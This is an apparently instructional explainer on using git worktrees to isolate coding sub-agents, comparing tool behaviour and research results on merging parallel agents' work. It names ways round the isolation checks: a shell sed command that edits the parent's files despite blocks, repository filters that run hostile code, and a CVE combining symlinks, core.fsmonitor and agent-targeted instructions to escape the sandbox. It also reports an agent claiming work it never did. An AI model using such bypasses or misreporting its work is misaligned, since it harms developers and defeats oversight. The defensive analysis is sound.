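A git worktree gives a sub-agent its own set of project files, so its ordinary edits don't overwrite the parent's. Both agents still use the same repository, so the copy is quick to create and the sub-agent's changes are easy to bring back into the parent's files.

### One repository, several working directories

Git records a project's history as a series of commits, each a snapshot of the project's files with a link to the commit before it. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work. Git stores all of this in a directory called `.git`. The files a developer edits are a copy that Git has "checked out", or written out, from one of the commits.

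Git also keeps two records about the working directory. `HEAD` identifies the branch or commit the directory is on, and the index holds the changes selected with `git add` for the next commit. Agents that share a directory also share these records. If a background sub-agent switches to another branch, the parent's files change too. If the sub-agent has added half of a rename to the index, the parent's next commit will include that half.

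According to Git's manual, a repository can have one main worktree, which is the developer's main checkout, and any number of linked worktrees. Suppose the web shop is in `/home/dev/shop` and a sub-agent has a linked worktree in `/home/dev/shop-rename`:

| Item | Where git keeps it for the sub-agent | Shared with the parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | `/home/dev/shop-rename` | No |
| `HEAD` and the index | `/home/dev/shop/.git/worktrees/shop-rename` | No |
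| Commits and stored file contents | `/home/dev/shop/.git/objects` | Yes |
| Branches and tags | `/home/dev/shop/.git/refs` | Yes |
| Repository settings | `/home/dev/shop/.git/config` | Yes, by default |

In the main checkout, `.git` is a directory, but in a linked worktree it is a small text file containing the path of the private folder in the table's second row. Git looks in that folder for `HEAD` and the index, and in the main `.git` directory for almost everything else.

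Because the store is shared, a new worktree doesn't need another copy of the project's history. When the sub-agent commits its work, the parent can use that commit immediately, without an upload or download. Git also won't check out the same branch in two worktrees unless forced to, so two agents are unlikely to commit to the same branch by accident.

Sharing can also let agents interfere with each other. `git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside in the shared store, so if two agents each stash some work, the first one to run `git stash pop` gets whichever changes were stashed last, which may be the other agent's. A sub-agent that changes a repository setting, such as the name on its commits, normally changes it for the parent too.

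Several coding agents rely on worktrees, although Git's manual still calls multiple checkouts "experimental". The manual advises against them for projects that include other repositories as submodules, because support for submodules is incomplete.

### The rename in its own worktree

These commands create a worktree for subtask (b), the rename from `price` to `unit_price`, and show the result:

```bash
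cd /home/dev/shop
git worktree add --lock --reason "rename in progress" \
    -b rename-price ../shop-rename main
git worktree list
```

The `add` command creates a branch called `rename-price` from the latest commit on `main` and checks it out in `../shop-rename`. The `--lock` option stops anyone from moving or deleting the worktree with ordinary git commands while the sub-agent is using it. It doesn't prevent changes to the files. A user can also lock an existing worktree with `git worktree lock`. The list looks something like this:

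```
/home/dev/shop         4f1c2ab [main]
/home/dev/shop-rename  4f1c2ab [rename-price] locked
```

Both directories are on the same commit, so they start with identical tracked files. The sub-agent makes its edits in `shop-rename` and commits them. The developer can then remove the directory:

```bash
cd /home/dev/shop-rename
git commit -a -m "Rename price to unit_price"
cd /home/dev/shop
git worktree unlock ../shop-rename
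git worktree remove ../shop-rename
```

Git will not remove a worktree that contains modified or untracked files without `--force`. Removing the worktree leaves the `rename-price` branch in place, so the committed rename can still be merged. If someone deletes the directory without git, `git worktree prune` clears the leftover record.

The parent now writes to `shop` and the sub-agent writes to `shop-rename`, so the parent's rounding change can no longer erase the sub-agent's rename, as it did in the earlier example. This separation also prevents the misleading test failure, because the parent's tests no longer load the sub-agent's half-finished files. Someone still has to merge the two branches, and any conflict between them may not appear until then.

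### Which commit the copy starts from

In Claude Code, a user can ask for worktrees in a prompt or add `isolation: worktree` to a sub-agent's definition. The harness then chooses a starting commit and creates the directory, by default under `.claude/worktrees/` in the repository.

Claude Code's default setting, `fresh`, starts the worktree from the default branch on the remote server, usually `main`. If nobody has fetched from the server in the past 24 hours, Claude Code tries to fetch the branch for up to five seconds and uses the copy it already has if that fails. A "fresh" worktree can be a day out of date, or more if the fetch fails. The alternative setting, `head`, starts from the current directory's commit, so it includes commits the developer hasn't pushed but not uncommitted edits.

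A clean base makes the sub-agent's branch easier to review, because the branch contains only the sub-agent's work. The developer's half-finished changes also can't break the sub-agent's tests. However, a clean base works badly when the task depends on those changes. Suppose the developer's uncommitted discount page from the earlier example also uses `item.price`. Under both settings, the sub-agent renames the field throughout its worktree and reports that it is done, but the discount page still uses the old name.

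KISS Sorcar, an open-source coding agent from UC Berkeley, handles this differently. As Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, explains, the harness copies the developer's uncommitted changes into the new worktree and saves them there as a baseline commit. The agent's commits come after it:

```
main checkout:   A --- B   (plus uncommitted discount page)
                        \
worktree:                D --- R
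```

`B` is the latest commit, `D` is the snapshot of the discount page, and `R` is the rename. KISS Sorcar brings the work back with git's `cherry-pick` command, which copies the changes from chosen commits onto another branch. It copies `R` but not `D`, so the developer gets the rename without a commit of their unfinished page. The original files stay untouched while the agent works.

The replay is likely to be harder when the agent has edited the uncommitted work. If the rename changes a line in the discount page, `R` modifies a file that doesn't exist in `B`, and git will probably report a conflict. The developer may then have to work out how the changes fit together, even though the agent saw the right files.

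| Starting point | Includes unpushed commits? | Includes uncommitted edits? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `fresh` (default) | No | No |
| Claude Code, `head` | Yes | No |
| Hermes, by default | No | No |
| KISS Sorcar | Yes | Yes |

According to Nous Research's *Git Worktrees*, Hermes uses a freshly fetched commit from the remote server. For the rename, the simplest solution in Claude Code is to commit the discount page first and set the base to `head`. For an unrelated bug fix, the clean default is better.

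The tools also differ in what they do when they can't create a worktree. KISS Sorcar runs the agent directly in the user's directory if the project isn't in git, has no commits, or isn't on a branch. Sen presents this as a way to avoid failures caused by the repository's state, but a user who expects isolation may not get it. Claude Code instead stops with an error if a user requests a worktree outside git and hasn't set up a replacement.

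Resuming an old session is less strict. If a scripted run can't safely return to its worktree, Claude Code usually refuses to start it. In some of these cases, it also erases the session's link to the worktree, so the next attempt runs in the current directory without isolation. A script that retries automatically could therefore edit the main checkout.

### Files and packages missing from the copy

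Git checks out only tracked files, which are those in the chosen commit. In most projects, git ignores some files, such as installed packages, build output, and the `.env` file that often holds passwords and local settings. A new worktree has none of these, so the shop may not start in it.

Claude Code can copy selected ignored files into each new worktree. The user lists them in a file called `.worktreeinclude`:

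```
.env
.env.local
config/secrets.json
```

Claude Code copies a file only if it matches the list in `.worktreeinclude` and git ignores it. A new file that the developer has neither committed nor told git to ignore, such as the discount page, is not copied, even if `.worktreeinclude` lists it.

Copying `.env` also restores some of the sharing that the worktree was supposed to remove. If the file contains the address and password of the shop's development database, both agents will use it. If the file sets the web server's port, both copies of the shop will try to use the same port.

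Installed packages are usually too large to copy this way, so the user or the agent runs the project's normal installation in the new directory. The installation can take longer than a small task such as a rename. This overhead grows quickly with Claude Code's `/batch` command, which Soldani says splits a change into 5 to 30 units and gives each its own sub-agent and worktree.

Worktrees can share a single package installation to save time. Nous Research provides tools that do this for developers working on Hermes's own interface, using a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. Sharing is convenient as long as every branch needs the same packages. But if one agent upgrades a package, the others start using the new version too, possibly in the middle of a test run.

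Anthropic's *Changelog* describes a setting for very large repositories, `worktree.sparsePaths`, that checks out only the directories a session needs. For the rename, those might be the orders module and its tests. Any use of `price` elsewhere in the shop would then be missing from the worktree, so the parent should first find out where the field appears.

Project instructions and scripts don't always follow the worktree either. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent in its own worktree takes its starting instructions from the parent's conversation, even if its branch has different instruction files. Claude Code's hook scripts receive two paths. The variable `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` points to the directory where the session started, and the `cwd` field points to the worktree. A hook that uses the wrong path could check the parent's copy of `models.py` and then approve an edit to the sub-agent's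 copy.

### Locks and clean-up

Claude Code releases its lock on a worktree when the agent finishes. If the process dies first, a later clean-up run releases the lock, but it never removes a lock that the user set. According to Anthropic, if the directory disappears while the sub-agent is still working, a command that would then run in the main checkout fails with an error.

When a sub-agent finishes without changing anything, Claude Code deletes its worktree immediately. Otherwise, the worktree stays on disk. A periodic clean-up removes old worktrees but skips any that contain modified files, untracked files or unpushed commits. This protects unfinished work, although abandoned copies can pile up. Scripted `claude -p --worktree` runs have no exit prompt, so Claude Code leaves their worktrees for the user to remove.

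In interactive sessions, when the user leaves a worktree that contains work, Claude Code instead asks whether to keep or remove it. Removing it deletes both the directory and the branch that Claude Code created for it. Plain `git worktree remove` keeps the branch, so a git user who expects the same behavior could lose commits.

Hermes cleans up more actively. When a sub-agent finishes with changes, Hermes archives the worktree, deletes the directory and keeps the branch for the parent to merge. The archive is a special commit containing the staged, unstaged and untracked files, and the user can restore it with one command. By default, Hermes keeps archives for 30 days. If it can't build a complete archive, for example because an untracked file is larger than 50 MB, it keeps the directory.

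The archive doesn't include ignored files. If the sub-agent wrote its test logs to an ignored folder, Hermes deletes them with the worktree. A sub-agent should therefore put anything the parent will need in its report or in a tracked file.

Sen explains that KISS Sorcar also records the state of each worktree in git's branch names and settings, so when it restarts after a crash, it can find unfinished tasks without a separate database. A lock on the repository keeps two tasks from merging at the same time. KISS Sorcar sets the developer's uncommitted changes aside during a merge and restores them afterwards, and without the lock, a second merge in the middle could mix up the two sets of changes.

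### Four checks on edits and commands

Git doesn't stop a program in one worktree from writing to another. Claude Code adds four checks of its own, which apply to sub-agents with their own worktrees and to every sub-agent started from a session that is already in one. For the rename, they would work like this:

| Check | Example that Claude Code blocks |
|---|---|
| File edits | The Edit tool tries to change `/home/dev/shop/orders/models.py` |
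| Command directory | A command would run in `/home/dev/shop`, or in a directory that Claude Code can't confirm is outside it |
| Git redirects | `git -C /home/dev/shop reset --hard`, which runs git in the main checkout |
| Command shape | `$TOOL status`, because the program's name is unknown until the command runs |

Claude Code reads a command's text to work out whether it will run git in the wrong place. If the text is too complicated to tell, the command-shape check refuses the command and suggests a simpler form, such as several separate commands. Users can't turn this check off. It will block some harmless commands, but a mistaken `git reset --hard` could discard a day of uncommitted work.

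Claude Code also checks that git treats a directory as separate before using it as a worktree. A damaged or altered `.git` file could point back to the main checkout. The directory would still look like a copy, but ordinary git commands run there would affect the developer's original files.

The main gap is that none of the four checks follows which files an ordinary shell command writes. Suppose the parent's brief mentions `/home/dev/shop/orders/models.py`, since that is where the parent found the field. If the sub-agent tries to edit that path with the Edit tool, Claude Code blocks it. But the sub-agent could run this command from its own worktree:

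```bash
sed -i 's/item\.price/item.unit_price/g' /home/dev/shop/orders/models.py
```

The command runs in the right directory and doesn't involve git, so it passes all four checks and changes the parent's file. The sub-agent can make this mistake just by following its instructions, because the path came from them. Giving paths relative to the top of the project, such as `orders/models.py`, makes this less likely.

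Claude Code's general permission rules may still catch the command, depending on the user's settings. These rules have gaps too. According to Anthropic's release notes for 9 November 2026, the path checks on `cp` and `mv` now also cover commands that spell out the program's location, such as `/bin/cp`. A setting from 30 October blocks paths outside the working directories, but only for the file-editing tools. Any approach that depends on recognising commands will probably keep needing fixes like these, because a shell has so many ways to write a file.

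The checks have other limits:

- PowerShell commands get only the command-directory check, so the other two command checks don't apply to them.
- The checks cover the repository where the user launched Claude Code and the main checkout linked to it. If the shop's mobile app is in a separate repository next door, they don't protect it.
- They restrict edits and commands, but they don't stop the Read tool from opening the main checkout. A sub-agent that follows an old path could read the parent's version of a file and draw the wrong conclusion about its own.

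Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.222 Major Updates* (2026) advises people who run sub-agents in worktrees to install v2.1.222, released in August, because it fixes a security problem in worktree isolation. The isolation therefore depends on the installed version as well as the settings.

### What the copies still share

Most conflicts between worktrees come from things other than project files, such as network ports. If the parent is running the shop on port 3000, the sub-agent's copy can't normally start there. The sub-agent's tests could then connect to the parent's server and pass or fail on the parent's code, and the sub-agent may not detect the mistake.

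A shared database causes similar confusion. If the sub-agent also renames the `price` column, the parent's copy of the shop will query a column that no longer exists. Removing the worktree won't undo the rename, because git doesn't track the database.

Other shared resources include:

- The `.git` directory. A sub-agent can delete a branch that nobody has checked out or change the repository's settings for everyone.
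- Saved permission approvals. As described earlier, telling Claude Code not to ask again about a command in one worktree normally applies in all of them.
- Project add-ons. Plugins installed for the project from the main checkout also load in its worktrees. If a worktree has no `.claude/skills` folder, Claude Code loads the main checkout's skills instead, and the same rule applies to sub-agent definitions in `.claude/agents`.
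- Caches outside the project. Package managers and build tools often keep downloaded or compiled files in the developer's home directory, where one agent can replace or corrupt something another is using.
- Credentials. Programs in either worktree can use the developer's saved keys and logged-in accounts.
- The network. Both agents can reach the same outside services, so both could use up the same API quota or send the same test email.

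Developers can separate some of these by hand. For example, they could give each worktree its own port and a small database with its own name. Copying the same `.env` file into every worktree would undo this, so a setup script needs to write different values into each copy. Claude Code lets users replace its worktree creation with a script called a `WorktreeCreate` hook, which could write these values. The script then has to copy any other local files itself, and the user needs a matching script to remove the worktree and its database.

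### Commands that run when git creates a worktree

Git can run programs as well as copy files when it creates a worktree. According to Git's documentation, `git worktree add` normally runs the repository's `post-checkout` hook, a script that developers may use to check or prepare a new working directory. Git didn't originally run the hook for new worktrees. In the Git mailing list's *'git worktree add' does not fire post-checkout hook* (2017), a contributor called this an oversight because cloning a repository and checking out a branch both run the hook.

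The repository's settings can also specify other programs for git to run. A filter driver changes files as git reads or writes them. Git LFS, for example, stores large files outside the repository and uses a filter to replace small pointer files with the real contents. Another setting, `core.fsmonitor`, specifies a program that reports changed files to git.

Cloning a repository doesn't normally copy its hooks or its `.git/config` file, so a stranger can't usually plant these commands just by publishing code. But an agent or installation script already running on the developer's machine can add them. Suppose the sub-agent in subtask (c) installs the currency package, and the package's installer quietly adds a filter to the shop's shared `.git` directory. The developer deletes that sub-agent's worktree, but the filter remains. The next time a harness creates a worktree, perhaps for the harmless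 rename, git could run the attacker's program under the developer's account.

Anthropic says it changed Claude Code because of this kind of tampering, since anything able to write to the repository could have added a filter. Until version 2.1.247, Claude Code ran the repository's filters when it created a worktree. It now skips them and refuses to create the worktree if it can't read the settings or turn off a suspicious one. Filters in the developer's global git settings still run, since a repository doesn't control those.

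According to Nous Research, Hermes turns off the repository's filters, hooks and `core.fsmonitor` during the checkout, both for whole sessions and for sub-agents' worktrees. In both tools, a project that depends on its own Git LFS filter gets pointer files instead of images or other large files until someone runs `git lfs pull`. An agent that doesn't know this might report the pointer files as corrupt.

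Symbolic links are another risk, and unlike hooks they can arrive with a cloned repository. Before version 2.1.212, a link in place of `.claude/worktrees` could make Claude Code create files outside the repository, but it now refuses to use such a link. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607* describes a more serious flaw, fixed in version 2.1.163. A malicious repository could combine links, Git's `core.fsmonitor` setting and instructions aimed at the agent to run code outside Claude Code's sandbox, which uses operating-system limits to restrict what its commands can reach.

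Nous Research says that worktrees provide "strong guarantees" that agents won't interfere with each other. The claim is reasonable for ordinary edits to tracked files, but too strong for databases, ports or a shell command with the wrong path. A worktree also isn't a security boundary. Its sub-agent runs under the developer's account and needs write access to the main repository's `.git` directory even to commit its own work. That is acceptable for the rename, where the likely problem is two agents editing the same file. The currency package could contain hostile code, so subtask (c) needs limits that the operating system enforces on every program the sub-agent starts.

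## Merging the copies, and what experiments found

When a sub-agent finishes in its own worktree, its changes are on a separate branch, and the parent or the developer still has to merge them. Git does most of this automatically, but it compares only text, so it can combine two working branches into a program that fails. Several research groups have measured whether separate copies are worth the extra step, and their results disagree.

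### Three-way merging

To merge two branches, git finds the last commit they share, known as the merge base, and compares each branch with it. This is called a three-way merge because it uses three versions of each file. Comparing only the two latest versions would show that a line differs between the branches, but not which branch changed it.

| Since the merge base | What git does |
|---|---|
| Neither branch has changed the passage | Keeps it as it was |
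| One branch has changed it | Takes that branch's version |
| Both branches have made the same change | Takes the change once |
| The branches have changed it in different ways | Stops and reports a conflict |

Suppose the sub-agent has committed its rename on the branch `rename-price`, and the parent has meanwhile committed its work on invoices to `main`. The developer merges the rename like this:

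```bash
cd /home/dev/shop
git merge rename-price
```

Most files have changed on only one branch, so git combines them on its own. The exception is `line_total`, the function from the earlier example. The sub-agent renamed `price` on its second line, and the parent added rounding on its third. Git reports a conflict even though the agents edited different lines, because there is no unchanged line between the two edits. It writes both versions into the file:

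```
def line_total(item):
<<<<<<< HEAD
    amount = item.price * item.quantity
    return round(amount, 2)
=======
    amount = item.unit_price * item.quantity
    return amount
>>>>>>> rename-price
```

The correct resolution combines the renamed line from the lower version with the rounded line from the upper one. When the two agents shared a directory, the same edits caused a lost update, and neither agent received an error. With separate branches, git won't finish the merge until someone resolves the conflict. An agent can still resolve it incorrectly, for example by keeping the whole upper version and losing the rename.

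In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that some merges failed only because two agents had indented or formatted code differently. They trained a small model to resolve these trivial conflicts. Having every agent run the same automatic formatter before committing would probably prevent many of them.

### Conflicts that git doesn't detect

A semantic conflict occurs when two changes merge without a textual clash but don't work together. Suppose the orders module passes each order line to the rest of the shop as a small record, and the sub-agent's rename changes a field in that record. The parent, in its own copy, writes a new invoice page that still uses the old name:

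```python
# orders/api.py, on the sub-agent's branch
def order_line(item):
    return {"name": item.name, "unit_price": item.unit_price}

# invoices/page.py, on the parent's branch
def amount_due(line, quantity):
    return line["price"] * quantity
```

The edits are in different files, so git merges them without reporting a conflict. Each branch works on its own, but in the merged shop, opening an invoice causes an error because the record no longer has a field called `price`.

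An error is the better outcome because someone will notice it. If the parent had written `line.get("price", 0)`, which substitutes zero when the field is missing, the shop would send customers invoices totaling zero.

The usual way to find these conflicts is to run the tests on the merged code, but this works only if a test covers both changes together. If the parent tested the invoice page with a made-up record that contains `price`, that test will still pass after the merge, while a test that sends a real order through to an invoice would fail. For a rename, searching the merged code for the old name is also a quick check.

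### Merge order and dependent subtasks

Suppose two more sub-agents have finished, one with a new discount page and one with a faster product search. If the developer merges all three branches before running the tests and a test fails, any branch or combination of branches could be responsible. If the developer tests after each merge, the failure first appears with the branch they have just added, and they can undo that merge and keep the others.

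The branch that triggers the failure isn't necessarily at fault. The discount page may have been correct when its agent wrote it, and it fails only because the developer merged the rename first. The merge order therefore determines which agent has to make the repair. For a rename, merging the discount page first is probably easier, because the rename sub-agent can repeat its search over the merged code and update the new uses of the old name.

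Other subtasks shouldn't start until earlier work has been merged. A sub-agent that writes tests for `unit_price` needs the rename in its files, or it will write tests that fail or invent the missing code. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) formalizes this rule with a graph of the project's tasks, in which an arrow from *u* to *v* means that *v* depends on *u*. Task *v* is ready only when every task with an arrow to it is complete and merged into the main branch.

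A developer using Claude Code could follow this rule and still start a sub-agent without the merged work, because new worktrees start from the remote server's copy by default. After merging the rename locally, the developer needs to push it or set the worktree base to `head`.

ParallelPilot, a tool for supervising several coding sessions, arranges tasks into "waves" for the same reason. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to fix the page numbering in a list of support tickets and add a button that exports the list. Both changes affect `tickets.py`, so the tool suggests making them one after the other. It also delays some tests for a different feature until that feature exists. A task in the second wave can start as soon as the work it depends on is ready, without waiting for the rest of the first wave.

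### CAID, a manager with engineers in worktrees

Geng and Neubig built a system called CAID (Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation) to test this way of working. A parent agent, which they call the manager, delegates to several sub-agents, which they call engineers. It works like this:

1. The manager reads the project and works out which parts depend on which. It also prepares the environment and commits any missing placeholders to the main branch, so that every engineer starts from the same base.
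2. It divides the work into one group of tasks per engineer. It keeps closely linked files in the same group and hands out only tasks that are ready.
3. Each engineer edits files in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests, and fixes any failures before committing.
4. The manager merges the commit into the main branch. If git reports a conflict, the engineer who made the commit brings the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits the work again.
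5. The manager updates its record of what is finished and assigns the next task.

The manager gives its instructions in a fixed format that lists the file, the functions to write and their dependencies. It also tells engineers not to commit changes to certain shared files, such as the `__init__.py` files that set up Python packages, since almost any task might require changing them.

Geng and Neubig describe the merges as "test-gated", but the engineer runs the tests before the merge, in a worktree that may lack another engineer's latest commit. A semantic conflict could therefore reach the main branch and remain there until a later engineer tests the updated code. In development runs on eight projects, having the manager review each round of work before merging seemed to help. The average share of passing tests was 60.2% with these reviews and 55.1% when engineers checked only their own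 work, but the reviews also raised the average runtime from 2,244 to 3,689 seconds.

### Scores, time and cost

Geng and Neubig used two benchmarks. Commit0-Lite contains 16 Python libraries with the function bodies removed, and agents try to write code that passes each library's tests. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. To save money, the researchers used a version in which a model grades the code without running the experiments. CAID used four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

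The table compares CAID with one agent working alone on the same model. Scores are out of 100, and runtime is the average per project or paper. The *p*-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if CAID were no better than a single agent.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, CAID | Runtime, one agent → CAID | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 1,804 → 2,080 s | 0.046 |
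| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1,178 → 1,449 s | 0.034 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2,525 → 3,042 s | <0.0001 |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 693 → 1,583 s | 0.006 |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 871 → 1,388 s | 0.095 |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 752 → 1,909 s | 0.007 |

The gains given in the paper's abstract, 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0-Lite, are both for MiniMax 2.5, the model that gained the most. Working alone on PaperBench, that model scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. Much of its improvement therefore came from producing something of value on papers where it had previously failed completely. The gains of about 6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a better guide for someone using a strong model.

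The *p*-values also make the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because they come from one-sided tests, which check only whether CAID is better. Two-sided tests, which also allow for CAID being worse, would double them. The PaperBench *p*-values for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM 4.7 would then be 0.09 and 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

CAID took longer than a single agent in every row, even though its engineers worked at the same time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite, it took more than twice as long. Anthropic's claim that three sub-agents finish in about the time of one applies to work on unrelated files, but CAID's engineers had to wait for each other's work, which the manager merged one commit at a time. CAID also cost more. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cost roughly doubled on PaperBench and more than quadrupled on Commit0-Lite.

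Letting the single agent run longer didn't produce the same gains. When Geng and Neubig doubled its limit from 100 to 200 steps, some scores rose slightly and others fell. Another option is to try a single agent first and use CAID only if it fails. On PaperBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running both and keeping the better result for each paper raised the score from 63.3 to 66.8, but took almost twice as long as CAID alone. A developer would also need a reliable way to tell which result was better.

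### How much of the gain comes from isolation

CAID differs from a single agent in at least two ways, since it splits up the task and also gives each engineer a separate copy of the files. To distinguish the two effects, Geng and Neubig ran another version in which a manager delegated as before but all the engineers shared one workspace. The manager assigned them different files and told them not to interfere with each other. The researchers ran this version only with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

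| Benchmark | One agent | Several agents, shared workspace | Several agents, worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

On Commit0-Lite, delegation alone added 3 points, and worktrees added another 3. On PaperBench, delegation in a shared workspace lowered the score by 1.7 points, and switching from that to worktrees raised it by 7.8. So all of the benefit on PaperBench appears to depend on separate copies.

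Geng and Neubig think the difference is due to how clearly the work divides. The libraries in Commit0-Lite already have files, imports and tests, so the manager can see where one task ends and another begins. In PaperBench, the manager has to invent the structure from a written paper. Its instructions for keeping the engineers' work separate are therefore likely to be less accurate, and engineers in a shared workspace have nothing else to stop them from interfering with each other.

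The 3-point gap on Commit0-Lite could easily be partly chance. The paper reports a significance test for CAID's gain over a single agent but not for the gain from using worktrees instead of a shared workspace, and individual runs vary a lot. Two CAID runs on the minitorch library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. A difference that large on one of the 16 libraries changes the average by 1.6 points, about half the gap.

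The two minitorch runs also show how much the result depends on the manager. In the better run, the manager assigned an engineer to `autodiff.py`, a file that many of the tests need. In the worse run, it never assigned that file, even though several engineers were working elsewhere.

More engineers didn't always help either. Scores on Commit0-Lite rose when the number of engineers went from two to four and fell when it went to eight. On a library called simpy, four engineers reached 92.1% and eight reached 44.3%. The four engineers each had different files, but when there were eight, the manager assigned several of them different functions in the same file, `events.py`, so the main branch received competing versions of it. On PaperBench, going beyond two engineers mostly added time and cost.

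### A shared workspace with version checks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, argue that worktrees let agents build on incompatible designs for too long before anyone notices. Their system, STORM, puts all the agents in one workspace and checks each edit as an agent makes it.

STORM gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. It accepts an edit only if none of the files the agent has read has changed since. In the web shop, it would prevent the invoice error like this:

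1. The parent reads version 4 of `orders/api.py`, which uses `price`, and begins writing the invoice page.
2. The sub-agent renames the field, which creates version 5.
3. The parent tries to save the invoice page. STORM rejects the edit because `orders/api.py` has changed since the parent read it.
4. STORM tells the parent which file is out of date. The parent reads it again and uses `unit_price`.

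Claude Code's narrower changed-file check would miss this problem. After rejecting an agent's edit, STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

As a second measure against semantic conflicts, STORM requires each engineer to put a short comment above any code it changes, giving the engineer's name and the code's purpose. Other agents that read the file can then see what the change is for.

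Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with their own rerun of Geng and Neubig's worktree method. They used three newer models:

| Benchmark and model | One agent | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Commit0-Lite, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Commit0-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
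| PaperBench, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| PaperBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 55.8 | 66.5 |

The rerun only partly supports the original result. Worktrees beat a single agent on PaperBench with two of the three models, but lost on Commit0-Lite with all three. Liu and colleagues also tested a shared workspace with instructions on Commit0-Lite, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shared workspace scored 65.4 and worktrees scored 63.8, so the 3-point advantage that Geng and Neubig found for separate copies disappeared. Liu and colleagues didn't report this comparison for PaperBench, where the original advantage was larger.

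With Claude Sonnet 4.6, worktrees averaged lower than the single agent only because of two libraries. The single agent scored 99.7% on chardet and 100% on pyjwt, while the worktree version scored 0.3% and 5.8%. One broken import could cause such a collapse by making nearly every test fail. On the other 14 libraries, worktrees averaged about 72.5% and the single agent about 61.7%. Across all 16, worktrees did better on seven, the same on four and worse on five. It would still be unfair to discard the two failures, since a bad merge is the risk that worktrees carry.

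The failures were worst where the parts of a project depended heavily on each other. Liu and colleagues sorted the libraries by how closely their tasks were linked. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, worktrees scored 82.1% on the most loosely linked group, ahead of the single agent's 77.7%. On the most tightly linked group, worktrees scored 36.3%, compared with 59.5% for the single agent and 70.9% for STORM. The measure of linkage relied partly on rejected work, so it isn't fully independent of the results. Still, the pattern fits the renamed-field problem, which arises only when one agent's code uses another's.

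STORM was the best method on PaperBench with all three models, but on Commit0-Lite the single agent did better with Qwen and DeepSeek when each library counted equally. STORM came first with every model when the measure was the share of all tests passed, which gives much more weight to large libraries. Liu and colleagues were comparing their own system with a rival method that they had set up themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

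The comments also seem to contribute much to STORM's results. When Liu and colleagues removed them, STORM's score on Commit0-Lite with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.5 to 70.9. The share of all tests passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, barely above the 24.0% for a shared workspace with instructions alone. Other systems could also ask agents to write such comments, although agents in separate worktrees wouldn't see each other's comments until after a merge.

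STORM took longer and cost more than the single agent or worktrees on Commit0-Lite. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single agent took about 6.5 hours and cost $66 for all 16 libraries, worktrees took 8.6 hours and cost $212, and STORM took 13 hours and cost $292. However, STORM's scores kept rising when the researchers raised the maximum number of engineers from four to eight, while CAID's did not. When the manager could use up to eight engineers, it used 6.4 on average and assigned only two to the simplest libraries.

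STORM's checks, like Claude Code's, cover the editing tool but not shell commands. They also don't stop one agent from testing another's half-finished work. Because STORM tracks whole files, it rejects some harmless edits when two agents are working on different functions in the same file. Even when STORM has accepted every edit correctly, the combined program can fail because the manager divided the task badly.

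### Two agents without a manager

CooperBench reports less favourable results for separate copies. Khatua and colleagues created 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that one person could reasonably add to the same code. In the "solo" condition, one agent adds both. In the "cooperative" condition, two agents each add one, working in separate containers and sending each other messages. The researchers then merge the results and run the tests for both features.

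With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents succeeded only about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The study also included MiniMax-M2 and two smaller Qwen models. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than average, so the decline matters more than the initial 68.6%.

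The agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models, but it didn't significantly improve their success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. Naming specific files and line numbers also helped. In one case, two agents avoided a textual conflict by agreeing on who would edit which lines, but they still failed because of a semantic conflict, as they had never discussed what values their code should use.

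Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures to find their causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the work as complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had no access to the first agent's copy, so it couldn't verify the report. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

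A developer can reduce this problem by having agents share something they can check. Khatua and colleagues suggest pasting the exact definition of a function into a message, or agreeing on precisely where each agent will insert code. Checking is easier for sub-agents in git worktrees than it was for the agents in CooperBench, because worktrees share one store of commits. Once a sub-agent has committed its work, its partner can read the code with `git show`.

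These results don't directly contradict CAID's, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | CAID | CooperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the work | A manager that tries to keep linked files together | The researchers, who chose features likely to overlap |
| How often tasks overlap | As little as the manager can arrange | The reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks |
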